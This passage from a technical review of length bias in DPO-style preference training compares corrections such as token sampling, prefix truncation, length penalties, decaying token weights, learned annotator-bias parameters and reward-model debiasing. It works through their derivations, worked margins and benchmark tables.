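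The one systematic effect of the variation is to raise the average loss, because the function −log σ(Δ) is convex. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.41, the expected loss is about 0.02 higher than the loss at the expected margin, 0.55. The increase is proportional to the variance of the log-ratios in the longer response, so minimising the loss slightly reduces the differences among tokens that sampling was meant to preserve.

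An experiment with SimPO is a cleaner test than Lu and colleagues' own comparison because SimPO already averages over tokens, so drawing a random subset leaves its expected margin unchanged and adds only noise. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Mistral 7B model with SimPO, with and without sampling. The length-controlled win rate was 20.0% without sampling and 19.6% with it, and the average answer length changed by less than 1%. If token-level variance were a valuable signal, the sampled version should have done better. It did only slightly worse, so the noise didn't do much harm.

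In Lu and colleagues' comparison, SamPO beat the rescaled average on Tulu2-13B, with a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% against 14.53%. But those runs differ in the scale of the margin as well as in sampling noise. A fairer control would multiply the averaged margin by the length of the shorter response, which gives SamPO's expected margin without the randomness. Lu and colleagues don't report such a run.

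In a variant called SamPO-TopK, the longer response contributes its T_m largest log-ratios instead of a random selection. This change lowered the length-controlled win rate from 17.6% to 14.34%, slightly below plain DPO's 15.02%. Answer length hardly changed (341 tokens against 339), and the average over the five benchmarks with checkable answers fell from 52.99 to 52.25.

A biased selection explains the drop better than lost variance does. The shorter response still contributes all its tokens, while the longer one contributes only those with the highest log-ratios. If log-ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top third average 0.55 above the mean. For 100 tokens and a β of 0.1, that adds about 5.5 to the longer response's reward. The expected margin of 0.3 becomes about 5.8 if the chosen response is longer and −5.2 if it is shorter. Real log-ratios may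 vary far less, but the selection always inflates the longer response's reward.

The top-K version therefore still has a length bias, even though its token counts are equal. Equal counts correct the margin only if the selected tokens represent the whole response fairly, or at least favour neither response. Top-K selection also limits the gradient to the selected tokens. In a long chosen response, training keeps raising the probability of the tokens that have already gained the most and does not directly correct those that have lost probability.

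### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao and colleagues' method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), equalises the token counts by truncating the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. It works with any loss defined on pairs of responses, including DPO and SimPO, and adds no hyperparameters.

They keep the beginning because a model writes from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The choice of the next token is also most uncertain near the start. But DPO gives every token in the sum the same weight, so hundreds of later tokens can outweigh a few decisive early ones.

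They also prove that truncation needn't change the optimal model. The proof uses the token-level version of DPO, in which every point in a response has a value V*, the best expected future reward from there. For the first k tokens of a response, the rewards add up to:

V*(prompt) + β · (sum of the first k log-ratios) − V*(after k tokens)

Now suppose that judges compared the first k tokens of two responses by the reward so far plus the value of what could still follow. Adding V*(after k tokens) cancels the last term, and the prompt's value cancels in the comparison because it is the same for both responses. This leaves the DPO margin computed from the first k log-ratios, so the same model is optimal for both kinds of comparison.

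The labels in a preference dataset compare complete responses, but truncation reuses them to compare beginnings. This is safe only if the response preferred as a whole also has the more promising beginning.

To check whether truncation changes the ranking, Xiao and colleagues let a model complete the truncated response and had a reward model compare the result with the uncut shorter response. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of cases for UltraFeedback's original responses, and in 93.8% and 98.5% for two datasets of responses generated by a Llama-3 model. The 98.5% figure is probably too high, because the same reward model had also labelled that dataset.

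The next table gives the results of adding truncation to DPO. As in Meng and colleagues' experiments, the Base models trained on UltraFeedback and the Instruct models on pairs of their own responses. The judge was DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so the win rates aren't comparable with those quoted earlier. Lengths are apparently in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Answer length |
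|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 | 1,569 → 1,401 |
| Llama-3 8B Base | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 | 1,644 → 1,403 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 | 1,998 → 1,615 |
| Gemma-2 9B Instruct | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 | 2,026 → 1,756 |

Truncation shortened the answers of all four models by 11% to 19%. The length-controlled win rate rose by more than 11 points for the Base models but by only 4.5 and 1.3 points for the Instruct models. A length correction should produce this pattern if the length imbalance is mostly in the Base data, as it was for the models that Meng and colleagues described.

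For the Llama-3 Instruct model, the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate both fell. Xiao and colleagues attribute lower raw win rates to the judge's preference for long answers. That may be right, but the seven-point drop on technical problems could also mean the shorter answers left out something useful.

All the DPO runs used a β of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Such a loose constraint tends to make answers longer, so plain DPO may have been an unusually weak baseline. The gains could well be smaller at a β of 0.1.

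Another experiment separates the effect of equal length from the effect of shortening. In one condition, Xiao and colleagues cut each response in the Mistral data to a fixed percentage of its own length, which preserves the length imbalance within each pair. In the other, they first equalised the lengths and then cut both responses by the same percentage. The table gives length-controlled win rates after DPO.

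| Part kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in proportion to own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| Equalised, then cut | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

DPO's win rate was 23.5% with a quarter of the equalised text, compared with 12.9% with the complete responses. Cutting in proportion raised it by at most 4.3 points. For SimPO, cutting in proportion lowered the win rate at every percentage, whereas equalised text gave about the same win rate as the complete responses at 25% and a higher one above that.

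On the same Mistral model, DPO with SamPO reached 22.4% at an average length of 1,319 characters, compared with 24.7% at 1,401 characters for truncation. SamPO, which draws tokens at random, thus achieved about four-fifths of truncation's improvement. Most of the benefit seems to come from using equal numbers of tokens, regardless of which tokens are used.

Truncation also raised SimPO's win rate from 20.0% to 24.2%, while random sampling had no effect. SimPO's averaging already removes the effect of token counts, so this gain probably comes from concentrating on the beginning of each response. These results are from single runs on one model, so the 2.3-point difference between truncation and sampling under DPO isn't decisive.

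### How much do the early tokens reveal?

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference in quality between responses usually appears early, which suggests that truncation need not remove it. They cut every response in several datasets to a percentage of its length, trained reward models on the truncated responses, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one of the datasets, Skywork. The table gives the reward models' accuracy and, in the last row, the DPO model's length-controlled win rate, all in per cent.

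| Training | Complete | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| Reward model, SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |
| DPO, Skywork | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |

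Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on the whole, and for RLHFlow it worked better. The DPO model trained on only the first quarter scored 21.13%, slightly below the 21.45% it scored before any preference training. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the results on that dataset show that the signal early in a response isn't just a by-product of how language models write.

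Although the totals were stable, accuracy on some types of pairs changed a lot. With 40% of the Skywork text, accuracy on chat pairs fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. A similar rise on reasoning pairs accounts for RLHFlow's improvement. The stable Skywork total therefore doesn't show that the discarded text had no value.

Qi and colleagues also confirmed Shao and colleagues' finding that DPO changes the early positions most. They applied this finding by having a DPO model write the first part of an answer and its reference model write the rest. For the same total drift from the reference model, these mixed answers earned higher rewards than answers generated by blending the two models throughout.

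In safety training, the preference signal is likely to come early, because a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its opening words. Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama-3 with DPO on pairs in which the safer response was chosen, then tested them on 500 harmful requests. Truncation raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3.

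Qi and colleagues don't recommend truncation as a general improvement. They warn that it produces "shallow alignment", which raises scores but may move a model further from what people value. They also say they have no theory of which parts of a response determine preferences. Their cuts preserve the ratio between the two responses' lengths, so the results don't test a length correction, but they do suggest how much information such a correction can safely discard.

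### What random drawing and truncation discard

The two methods discard the same number of tokens, but from different places. Suppose the log-ratios of a 300-token chosen response add up to +5, and those of a 100-token rejected response add up to −5. The next table compares the margins at β = 0.1 when each response's log-ratios are concentrated in its first 50 tokens, spread evenly, or concentrated in its last 50 tokens.

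| Position of the log-ratios | DPO | SamPO, on average | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Spread evenly | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Last 50 tokens | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Random sampling keeps a third of the chosen response's reward, wherever in the response that reward falls. Truncation keeps all of the reward if it comes early and none if it comes late. Because the reward usually comes early, truncation tends to keep more of it than sampling does.

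Random drawing becomes better than truncation when the end of a response decides its quality. In a maths solution, truncation can remove the final answer from the longer response in every epoch, whereas random drawing sometimes includes it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit but say that methods like DPO are rarely used for such tasks. The maths experiments of Yan, Pan and their colleagues suggest that this use isn't so rare.

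Truncation can also hurt when the two responses are close in quality. Xiao and colleagues added it to SimPO on three datasets of a Llama-3 model's responses. On the dataset with the smallest quality gap, 93.8% of rankings survived truncation, and the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points. On the other two, more than 98% survived, and the win rate rose by 2.0 and 2.9 points. They conclude that truncation's benefit depends on preserving the ranking. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Base had the lowest share of rankings survive, 91.4%, and still gained under both DPO and SimPO. The imbalance in its training data may have left more bias to correct.

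Both methods always keep the shorter response's end token but can drop the longer one's. Truncation always drops it, and random drawing keeps it with probability T_m/T, which is one in three for a pair of 300 and 100 tokens. When the chosen response is shorter, training therefore raises the probability of stopping where it ends, with little or no offsetting effect from the rejected response's end token. When the chosen response is longer, training lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected one ended, and seldom or never teaches the model to stop where the chosen one ended.

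Sampling equal numbers of tokens can therefore still teach a model to prefer longer or shorter responses. This might be why truncation lengthened the answers of SimPO's two Base models by 9% and 11%, and why outputs shrank to two words when Yamamoto and Kawahara applied the sampling correction to data with shorter chosen responses. Leaving the end token out of both sums, or keeping it in both, would test this explanation.

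## How do length penalties, token weights and bias parameters work?

A length penalty or a bias parameter adds a term to the reward margin that accounts for the judges' preference for long answers, so the language model doesn't have to learn that preference. Token weights make some tokens, usually the late ones, count less. Of these methods, only token weights reduce the distortion from summing over unequal numbers of tokens. Other methods leave DPO's loss unchanged and instead change the preference pairs or the reward model that labels them.

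### A penalty for every token

Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective and then derived the loss from it. Their method, R-DPO, maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − α · T − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here T is the length of the response and α is the price of each token. The reward r still describes what the judges prefer, including any preference for length. In DPO's derivation, r − α · T now takes the place of r, so the optimal model is:

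π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α · T)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the judges' reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α · T + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model explains the labels by r, without the penalty. The terms with Z(x) cancel as usual, and the loss for a pair becomes:

−log σ(Δ + α · (T_w − T_l))

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign. It raises the total when the chosen response is longer, and because the loss fits only the total to the labels, the implicit reward no longer has to supply that amount. Suppose that 73% of the time, judges prefer the response that is 100 tokens longer. The loss over such comparisons is lowest when the total for the longer response is 1. Plain DPO can reach that total only by making the longer response relatively more probable. With α at 0.01, the length term supplies the whole amount, so Δ can stay at zero.

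The gradient has the same direction as in DPO, but the pair's weight becomes β · σ(−Δ − α · (T_w − T_l)). The table gives the σ factor at the first training step, when Δ is zero.

| α | Lengths 300/100 (chosen/rejected) | Lengths 200/200 | Lengths 100/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |

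Park and colleagues compare this to a separate learning rate for each example that changes in proportion to the length difference, though the change isn't really proportional because σ flattens out. With α at 0.05, a difference of 200 tokens reduces a pair's weight to almost zero if the chosen response is longer. If the chosen response is shorter, the pair keeps nearly its full weight until its margin approaches 10, so the drop in weight that normally stops DPO from pushing the margin too far happens much later.

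The right α therefore depends on how long the responses are. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 on HH-RLHF, and 0.02 and 0.05 on the shorter summaries of TL;DR. (One passage prints the TL;DR values as 0.2 and 0.5, apparently by mistake.) The right α also depends on β, because R-DPO is the same as DPO with the reference model's probability for every token multiplied by exp(−α/β). With α at 0.01, this factor is 0.90 when β is 0.1 and 0.82 when β is 0.05, so the same α has a stronger effect when β is smaller.

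### What the penalty achieved

In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. At a given β, the penalty made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

The gains are larger when models with a penalty and a small β are compared with models that wrote equally long answers with no penalty and a β of 0.5. The penalised models, with β at 0.05 and apparently 0.1 (the paper prints 0.01, which isn't among its listed runs), had win rates close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and close to 15% higher on TL;DR. A β of 0.5 keeps answers short by holding the model close to its reference in every respect, which also limits what it can learn about quality. The penalty restrains only length, so β can be small.

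The length penalty had a much smaller effect in a test on another model. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback with β at 0.1. With α at 0.05, the average MT-Bench score was 6.50, compared with 6.48 for plain DPO, and answers averaged 269 tokens instead of 276. The average score rose on opening questions and fell on follow-ups. The small effect is surprising because an α of 0.05 should be a severe penalty for answers of this length. With the same α, β and dataset, Liu and colleagues found that R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 5% to 34% shorter than DPO's.

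### How large should the penalty be?

The earlier estimate of how labels lengthen answers also gives a natural value for α. If the judges' reward rises by c per token and response lengths have variance v, the average length grows by about c · v/β. The penalty changes this to (c − α) · v/β, so setting α equal to c would cancel the growth from the labels.

The gap between chosen and rejected lengths is about c · v, which makes c roughly 0.0007 on HH-RLHF and 0.015 on TL;DR. Park and colleagues used penalties about 7 to 14 times as large as c on HH-RLHF and 1.4 to 3.4 times as large on TL;DR. By this calculation, the optimal penalised model should write shorter answers than the SFT model, but answers still grew slightly even with the larger penalties. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or the growth has causes besides the labels.

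The sum over tokens may be one of them, because the penalty doesn't correct it. With a and b again as the mean token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the total inside R-DPO's loss is:

β · (a − b) · (T_w + T_l)/2 + (α + β · (a + b)/2) · (T_w − T_l)

The second term disappears only if a + b equals −2α/β. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the probability of both responses must have fallen by about 10% per token. If training has made both responses more probable, the penalty adds to the existing distortion.

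R-DPO also doesn't prevent the shortcut that probably caused the collapse on pairs with a shorter chosen response. It gives those pairs more weight and requires a larger margin for them, so it might well worsen the collapse on the subset that made Tulu2-13B collapse. Nobody appears to have tested R-DPO on that subset. However, Ferrara and colleagues report that an α of 0.02 collapsed their model on MultiPref, where they had to use 0.005.

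### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, discounts the longer response's extra tokens with an exponent. Let T_m be the shorter of the two lengths and p_i the model's probability for the i-th token, given everything before it. LD-DPO replaces the probability of a response with:

π̂(y | x) = (p_1 · … · p_{T_m}) · (p_{T_m + 1} · … · p_T)^ρ

The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues call it α, although it has nothing to do with R-DPO's α. For the shorter response, the second bracket is empty and nothing changes. If the reference model's probability gets the same treatment, the reward of the longer response becomes:

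β · (sum of the first T_m log-ratios + ρ · sum of the remaining log-ratios)

Setting ρ to 1 gives plain DPO, and setting it to 0 drops the extra tokens, as truncation does. With ρ at 0.5, a 300-token response paired with a 100-token one counts as 200 tokens. Each extra token's contribution to the gradient is also multiplied by ρ.

The justification for the exponent ρ is weak. Liu and colleagues split the probability p of each extra token into p^ρ, which they label "other preferences", and p^(1−ρ), which they label "verbosity preference", and then discard the second factor. Both factors are powers of p, so the split can't measure how much of p comes from a preference for length, and ρ is just a setting to tune.

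The paper's formula is also easy to misapply, because it defines the change only for the trained model. Suppose the extra 200 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, ρ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If the reference model's probability is left unchanged, the longer response starts training with a reward of 5 instead of 0. A pair then has almost no weight if the chosen response is longer and almost full weight if the rejected response is longer, exactly as in R-DPO with α at 0.025. Liu and colleagues probably intended the reference model to change too, because they say that only the shared length matters when ρ is 0, which is true only if both models change.

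The next table compares DPO, R-DPO and LD-DPO on AlpacaEval 2, for the six models on which they also tested SamPO.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate: DPO / R-DPO / LD-DPO | Tokens: start / DPO / R-DPO / LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B Base | 6.70 / 7.64 / 10.37 | 220 / 266 / 198 / 208 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 25.52 / 26.27 / 28.20 | 452 / 487 / 461 / 449 |
| Llama3-8B Base | 12.58 / 12.15 / 16.82 | 167 / 235 / 155 / 144 |
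| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.21 / 41.07 / 44.00 | 326 / 393 / 318 / 308 |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 10.20 / 8.79 / 12.14 | 173 / 204 / 168 / 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.63 / 38.85 / 40.88 | 373 / 437 / 365 / 356 |

Compared with DPO, LD-DPO raised the win rate by 1.9 to 5.3 points and shortened answers by 8% to 39%. All six models wrote shorter answers than they did before preference training, so LD-DPO does more than undo the growth in length that DPO causes. The end token may contribute to this, as it may with sampling and truncation, because LD-DPO discounts it only in the longer response.

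The comparison with R-DPO isn't quite even, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of ρ for LD-DPO but fixed R-DPO's α at 0.05. For the three models already tuned by their developers, the best ρ was 0.3 for Llama2, 0.5 for Llama3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. The best values for the Base models were 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length, but three model families are weak evidence for a trend.

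Llama3-8B-Instruct was also tested over the full range of ρ. Answers became much shorter as ρ fell from 1 to 0.5, but only a little shorter below 0.5. The win rate peaked at 0.5, so the extra tokens seem to carry some useful information about quality that truncation discards.

### Weights that decay with position

LD-DPO treats all extra tokens alike, and tokens within the shared length keep full weight wherever they stand. Shao and colleagues instead let the weight fall steadily from the first token onwards, because DPO changes the early positions most and the model is already confident about the later ones. Their method, D2PO, has the margin:

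Δ = β · (sum of γ^t · log-ratio of token t in y_w) − β · (sum of γ^t · log-ratio of token t in y_l)

The position t starts at 0, and the decay factor γ is slightly below 1 (it is unrelated to SimPO's target margin, also written γ). Exponential decay was chosen over linear, polynomial, stepwise and cosine decay because it was simple and worked well.

The decay also limits how much length can matter. The weights of a response with T tokens add up to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is always below 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.98, for example, the weights add up to about 43 for 100 tokens and about 50 for 300. The next table uses the earlier example, where the mean log-ratios are +0.05 for the chosen response and +0.02 for the rejected one, spread evenly across the tokens, and β is 0.1.

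| Lengths, chosen/rejected | DPO | LD-DPO, ρ = 0.5 | D2PO, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 300/100 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 100/300 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 300/300 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

LD-DPO with this ρ moves the margins of the unequal pairs halfway towards those of truncation. Decay makes all four margins nearly equal, even though its formula includes no comparison of the two lengths. It also shrinks them. A 300-token response with evenly spread log-ratios contributes a sixth as much as it does in DPO, so the same β lets the model move further from its reference. The effect is weaker in practice, because the log-ratios that matter tend to come early.

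The drawback is that late tokens contribute very little to training. With γ at 0.98, token 200 has a weight of about 0.02. As with truncation, this could harm performance in maths, but Shao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K and another maths benchmark and report no loss of general ability.

They also offer a theoretical argument for an intermediate γ. It bounds how far the trained model's expected reward can fall short of the optimal model's. Let H be the maximum length, R the largest possible reward per token, S the sum of the weights over H tokens, and TV the average distance between the two models' next-token distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is then:

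2R · (H − S + S² · TV)

A small S gives later rewards little weight, which makes H − S large. A large S lets errors build up over many tokens, which makes S² · TV large. If TV stays fixed, the bound is lowest when S is 1/(2 · TV). With TV at 0.01, that gives an S of 50 and, for long responses, a γ of about 0.98. With TV below 1/(2H), the bound is lowest with no decay (γ = 1), so Shao and colleagues' conclusion that the best γ must lie strictly between 0 and 1 doesn't always follow. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so the γ that minimises it may not train the best model.

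Shao and colleagues report gains over plain DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard when the models trained on their own responses. They also tried dropping the reference model, as SimPO does. When a model wrote both responses, the reference model tends to give them similar probabilities, so removing it changes the margin less. The best version without a reference model reached a length-controlled win rate of 62.4% and an Arena-Hard win rate of 63.6%.

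Decay matters even more in that version, where a plain sum of log-probabilities gives long responses much lower scores than short ones. In the earlier SimPO example, the sums were −50 for 100 tokens and −150 for 300. With γ at 0.98, they become −22 and −25.

### A learned parameter for the judges' bias

With R-DPO, developers have to choose the size of the penalty. BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), which Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the size of the correction from the labels. Developers only have to declare an attribute they regard as a source of bias, which can be length, formatting or anything else a program can detect in a response.

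For each response, let A be 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Ferrara and colleagues assume that annotator k judges by r(x, y) + τ_k · A, where τ_k measures that annotator's bias. (They write it θ_k.) The extra term doesn't involve the partition function, so DPO's derivation goes through unchanged and the loss for a pair becomes:

−log σ(Δ + τ_k · (A_w − A_l))

Training adjusts τ_k and the language model together. Only the language model generates answers afterwards, so the part of the preference that τ_k accounts for doesn't affect them. If every τ_k is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

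R-DPO fits the same formula. Ferrara and colleagues allow attributes with continuous values, so if A is the number of tokens and τ is fixed at α, the added term is R-DPO's penalty. Training would set a learned coefficient to a value that explains the labels, but a fixed one can overcorrect and teach the model to prefer short answers. Ferrara and colleagues describe R-DPO's result on their data this way.

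For length, they use a simpler attribute. A response counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one in the pair. Three kinds of pair then affect the parameter differently:

| Pair | A_w − A_l | Effect on τ | Weight σ at Δ = 0 and τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long response chosen | 1 | Rises | 0.31 |
| Similar lengths | 0 | None | 0.50 |
| Long response rejected | −1 | Falls | 0.69 |

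Each pair moves τ by an amount set by the same σ that weights the pair in the language model's gradient, so τ stops changing when the pairs won by the longer response have the same total weight as the pairs won by the shorter one. In effect, BA-DPO rebalances the dataset during training.

In MultiPref, the longer response wins with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. If the margins stayed at zero, τ would settle at 0.99, where each pair won by the longer response has a weight of 0.27 and each pair won by the shorter one has 0.73. The two groups then have equal total weight, since 73% of 0.27 equals 27% of 0.73. In practice, the language model learns at the same time and accounts for some of the longer responses' wins. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, τ ended at about 0.8, and for one with 8 billion, it ended at about 0.7.

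Ferrara and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in the bias parameters, so with the language model held fixed, gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. But the loss has no minimum if an annotator always chooses the response with the attribute, or always the one without it. If the chosen response were always much shorter, τ would keep falling and every pair would lose its weight. BA-DPO would then attribute all the labels to bias and stop learning from them, whereas R-DPO would give the same pairs more weight. If τ fell quickly enough, BA-DPO might prevent the collapse, though the model would learn little about quality.

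### One bias parameter or one per annotator?

Ferrara and colleagues describe three versions. The pooled version has a single τ for all judgments and doesn't require annotator identities. The naive per-annotator version has a separate parameter for each annotator. In the shared-mean version, each annotator's bias is a common mean plus a personal deviation.

The naive version can express the same biases as the shared-mean version but learns them more slowly. Each judgment changes only the parameter of the annotator who made it, whereas every judgment on a pair that differs in the attribute changes the shared mean. With plain gradient descent and m annotators who contribute equally, the average of the separate parameters moves m times more slowly than the shared mean, which would be a factor of 227 on MultiPref. The Adam optimiser takes larger steps for rarely updated parameters, which reduces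 the factor to about 3.5 by the paper's rough estimate. In the experiments, the naive average reached only 61% of the shared mean for length, which leaves more of the bias for the language model to learn.

The pooled and shared-mean versions produced almost the same language models. The model's input doesn't identify who judged a pair, so the model cannot represent personal deviations, and only removing the common preference affects its answers. The deviations are still useful for checking the annotators. In a test with artificial biases, the estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values.

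That test used UltraFeedback responses signed with names that suggest a gender and a race. The simulated annotators favoured some names. DPO raised the probability of the favoured names from about 0.5 to at least 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

With real annotators and length as the attribute, it removed about half:

| Model | Tokens before | After DPO | After BA-DPO, pooled | After BA-DPO, shared mean |
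|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 289 | 385 | 341 | 335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 310 | 378 | 344 | 347 |

Ferrara and colleagues note that a longer answer is sometimes better, so some of the remaining growth may be legitimate. They also measured how much better the implicit reward predicted held-out labels when one response was long than when the lengths were similar. With DPO, the difference was 13 percentage points for the small model and 9 for the large one. BA-DPO reduced it to at most 2 and 5 points, respectively.

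The attribute is also a crude measure of length. About 41% of the judgments compare responses that differ in length by less than a factor of 1.5, and these get no correction. Above that threshold, a response five times as long as the other gets the same correction as one 1.5 times as long. Like R-DPO, BA-DPO keeps the plain sum over tokens, so unequal token counts can still distort Δ.

### Correcting the data or the reward model

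Developers can also remove length bias before DPO starts. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a procedure called DICE, which uses a model's own implicit reward to make new training data. A model already trained with DPO writes several answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest implicit reward becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. The current model then serves as the reference for another round of DPO.

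Without a correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Some of this gap would arise even in a model with no bias toward long answers, because the implicit reward tends to grow with length on text the model itself generated. Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards then widens the gap.

Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty before ranking the answers:

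r(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − α · (length in characters)

The length term is negative here because the formula scores answers directly, whereas in R-DPO the term helps to explain labels that already exist. Finding α also takes much less computation, because testing a value only requires ranking the same answers again, without any training. DICE uses random search to find the value that brings the average length difference closest to zero. A value of 0.023 reduced the difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

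The formula minimises the absolute value of the average length difference, not the "average absolute difference" the paper describes. Large differences in opposite directions can therefore cancel, leaving an average near zero even when the responses in each pair differ in length. The next round also uses DPO's ordinary loss, which still sums over unequal numbers of tokens.

DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a Mistral-based model and 9.4 points for a Llama-3 model. These gains come from the whole procedure, which also mixes some of the original preference pairs into the new data to preserve what the model learned from them.

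LIFT-DPO, which Liu and colleagues credit to Yuan and colleagues, adds length instructions to the prompts. When a prompt asks for a certain length, the model can learn to prefer answers of that length as part of following the instruction instead of as a general habit. Like relabelling, this does not change the loss.

Pipelines with a separate reward model can correct that model instead. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, proposed a method called DIR in December 2025. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whether or not the relationship is linear. The reward model should learn as much as possible about which response people prefer, while its predictions reveal as little as possible about a declared attribute such as length. The objective is to maximise:

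I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; attribute)

Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so Li and colleagues use bounds. For the first, training with the usual Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound. For the second, they train a small extra network q to guess the attribute from the reward model's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes its scores. The debiasing term is the average over a batch of:

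log q(attribute of pair i | states of pair i) − average over j of log q(attribute of pair j | states of pair i)

If the hidden states contain no information about the attribute, q predicts the true attribute no better than one taken from another pair, and the difference averages zero. The two networks train alternately, with the extra network learning to predict the attribute better and the reward model changing its hidden states to make prediction harder. The paper's formula for this term has an extra minus sign, which would reward the model for encoding the attribute, but the text makes clear that the term is meant to penalise this.

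Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, formatting and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and report less bias and better results after reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but a reward model corrected with DIR could still help by labelling pairs for DPO. Applying DIR's term to the language model itself would be riskier, because the model may need to keep track of length to stop at the right point.

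### What each method requires

The last column of the table leaves out β and the other settings that DPO already has.

| Method | What it changes | What it must be told | Added settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | Adds α · (T_w − T_l) to the margin | Response lengths | One: α |
| LD-DPO | Multiplies the extra tokens' log-probabilities by ρ | Response lengths | One: ρ |
| D2PO | Multiplies the log-ratio at position t by γ^t | Nothing | One: γ |
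| BA-DPO, pooled | Adds a learned bias term to the margin | The attribute and how to detect it | A learning rate for τ and, for length, the 1.5 threshold |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | Adds a learned mean and personal deviations to the margin | The attribute and who made each judgment | The same as the pooled version |
| DICE's length correction | Changes which of the model's answers become chosen and rejected | Response lengths | One: α, found by automatic search |
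| LIFT-DPO | Adds length instructions to prompts | The lengths to ask for | None in the loss |
| DIR | Adds a debiasing term to a separate reward model's loss | The attribute of each pair | λ, plus an extra network with its own learning rate and number of updates |

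## Which correction trains most stably?

No correction is the most stable on every measure. SamPO has the best record on UltraFeedback, where it preserved benchmark scores and varied little between repeated runs, but on MultiPref it produced longer answers than plain DPO. R-DPO controls length more reliably, as long as the penalty suits the dataset. SimPO's results vary most from model to model. Averaging with a reference model might be as stable as any of these, but it hasn't been tested enough to tell.

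Stability here covers four measurable things. Answer length should level off during training instead of growing with every epoch. Benchmark scores should stay at or above the starting model's. Moderate changes in β, or in an added setting such as R-DPO's α, shouldn't alter the result much. Changing the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the data, should produce nearly the same model. A method could pass all four tests by barely changing the model, so the win rate matters too.

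### Five losses on UltraFeedback

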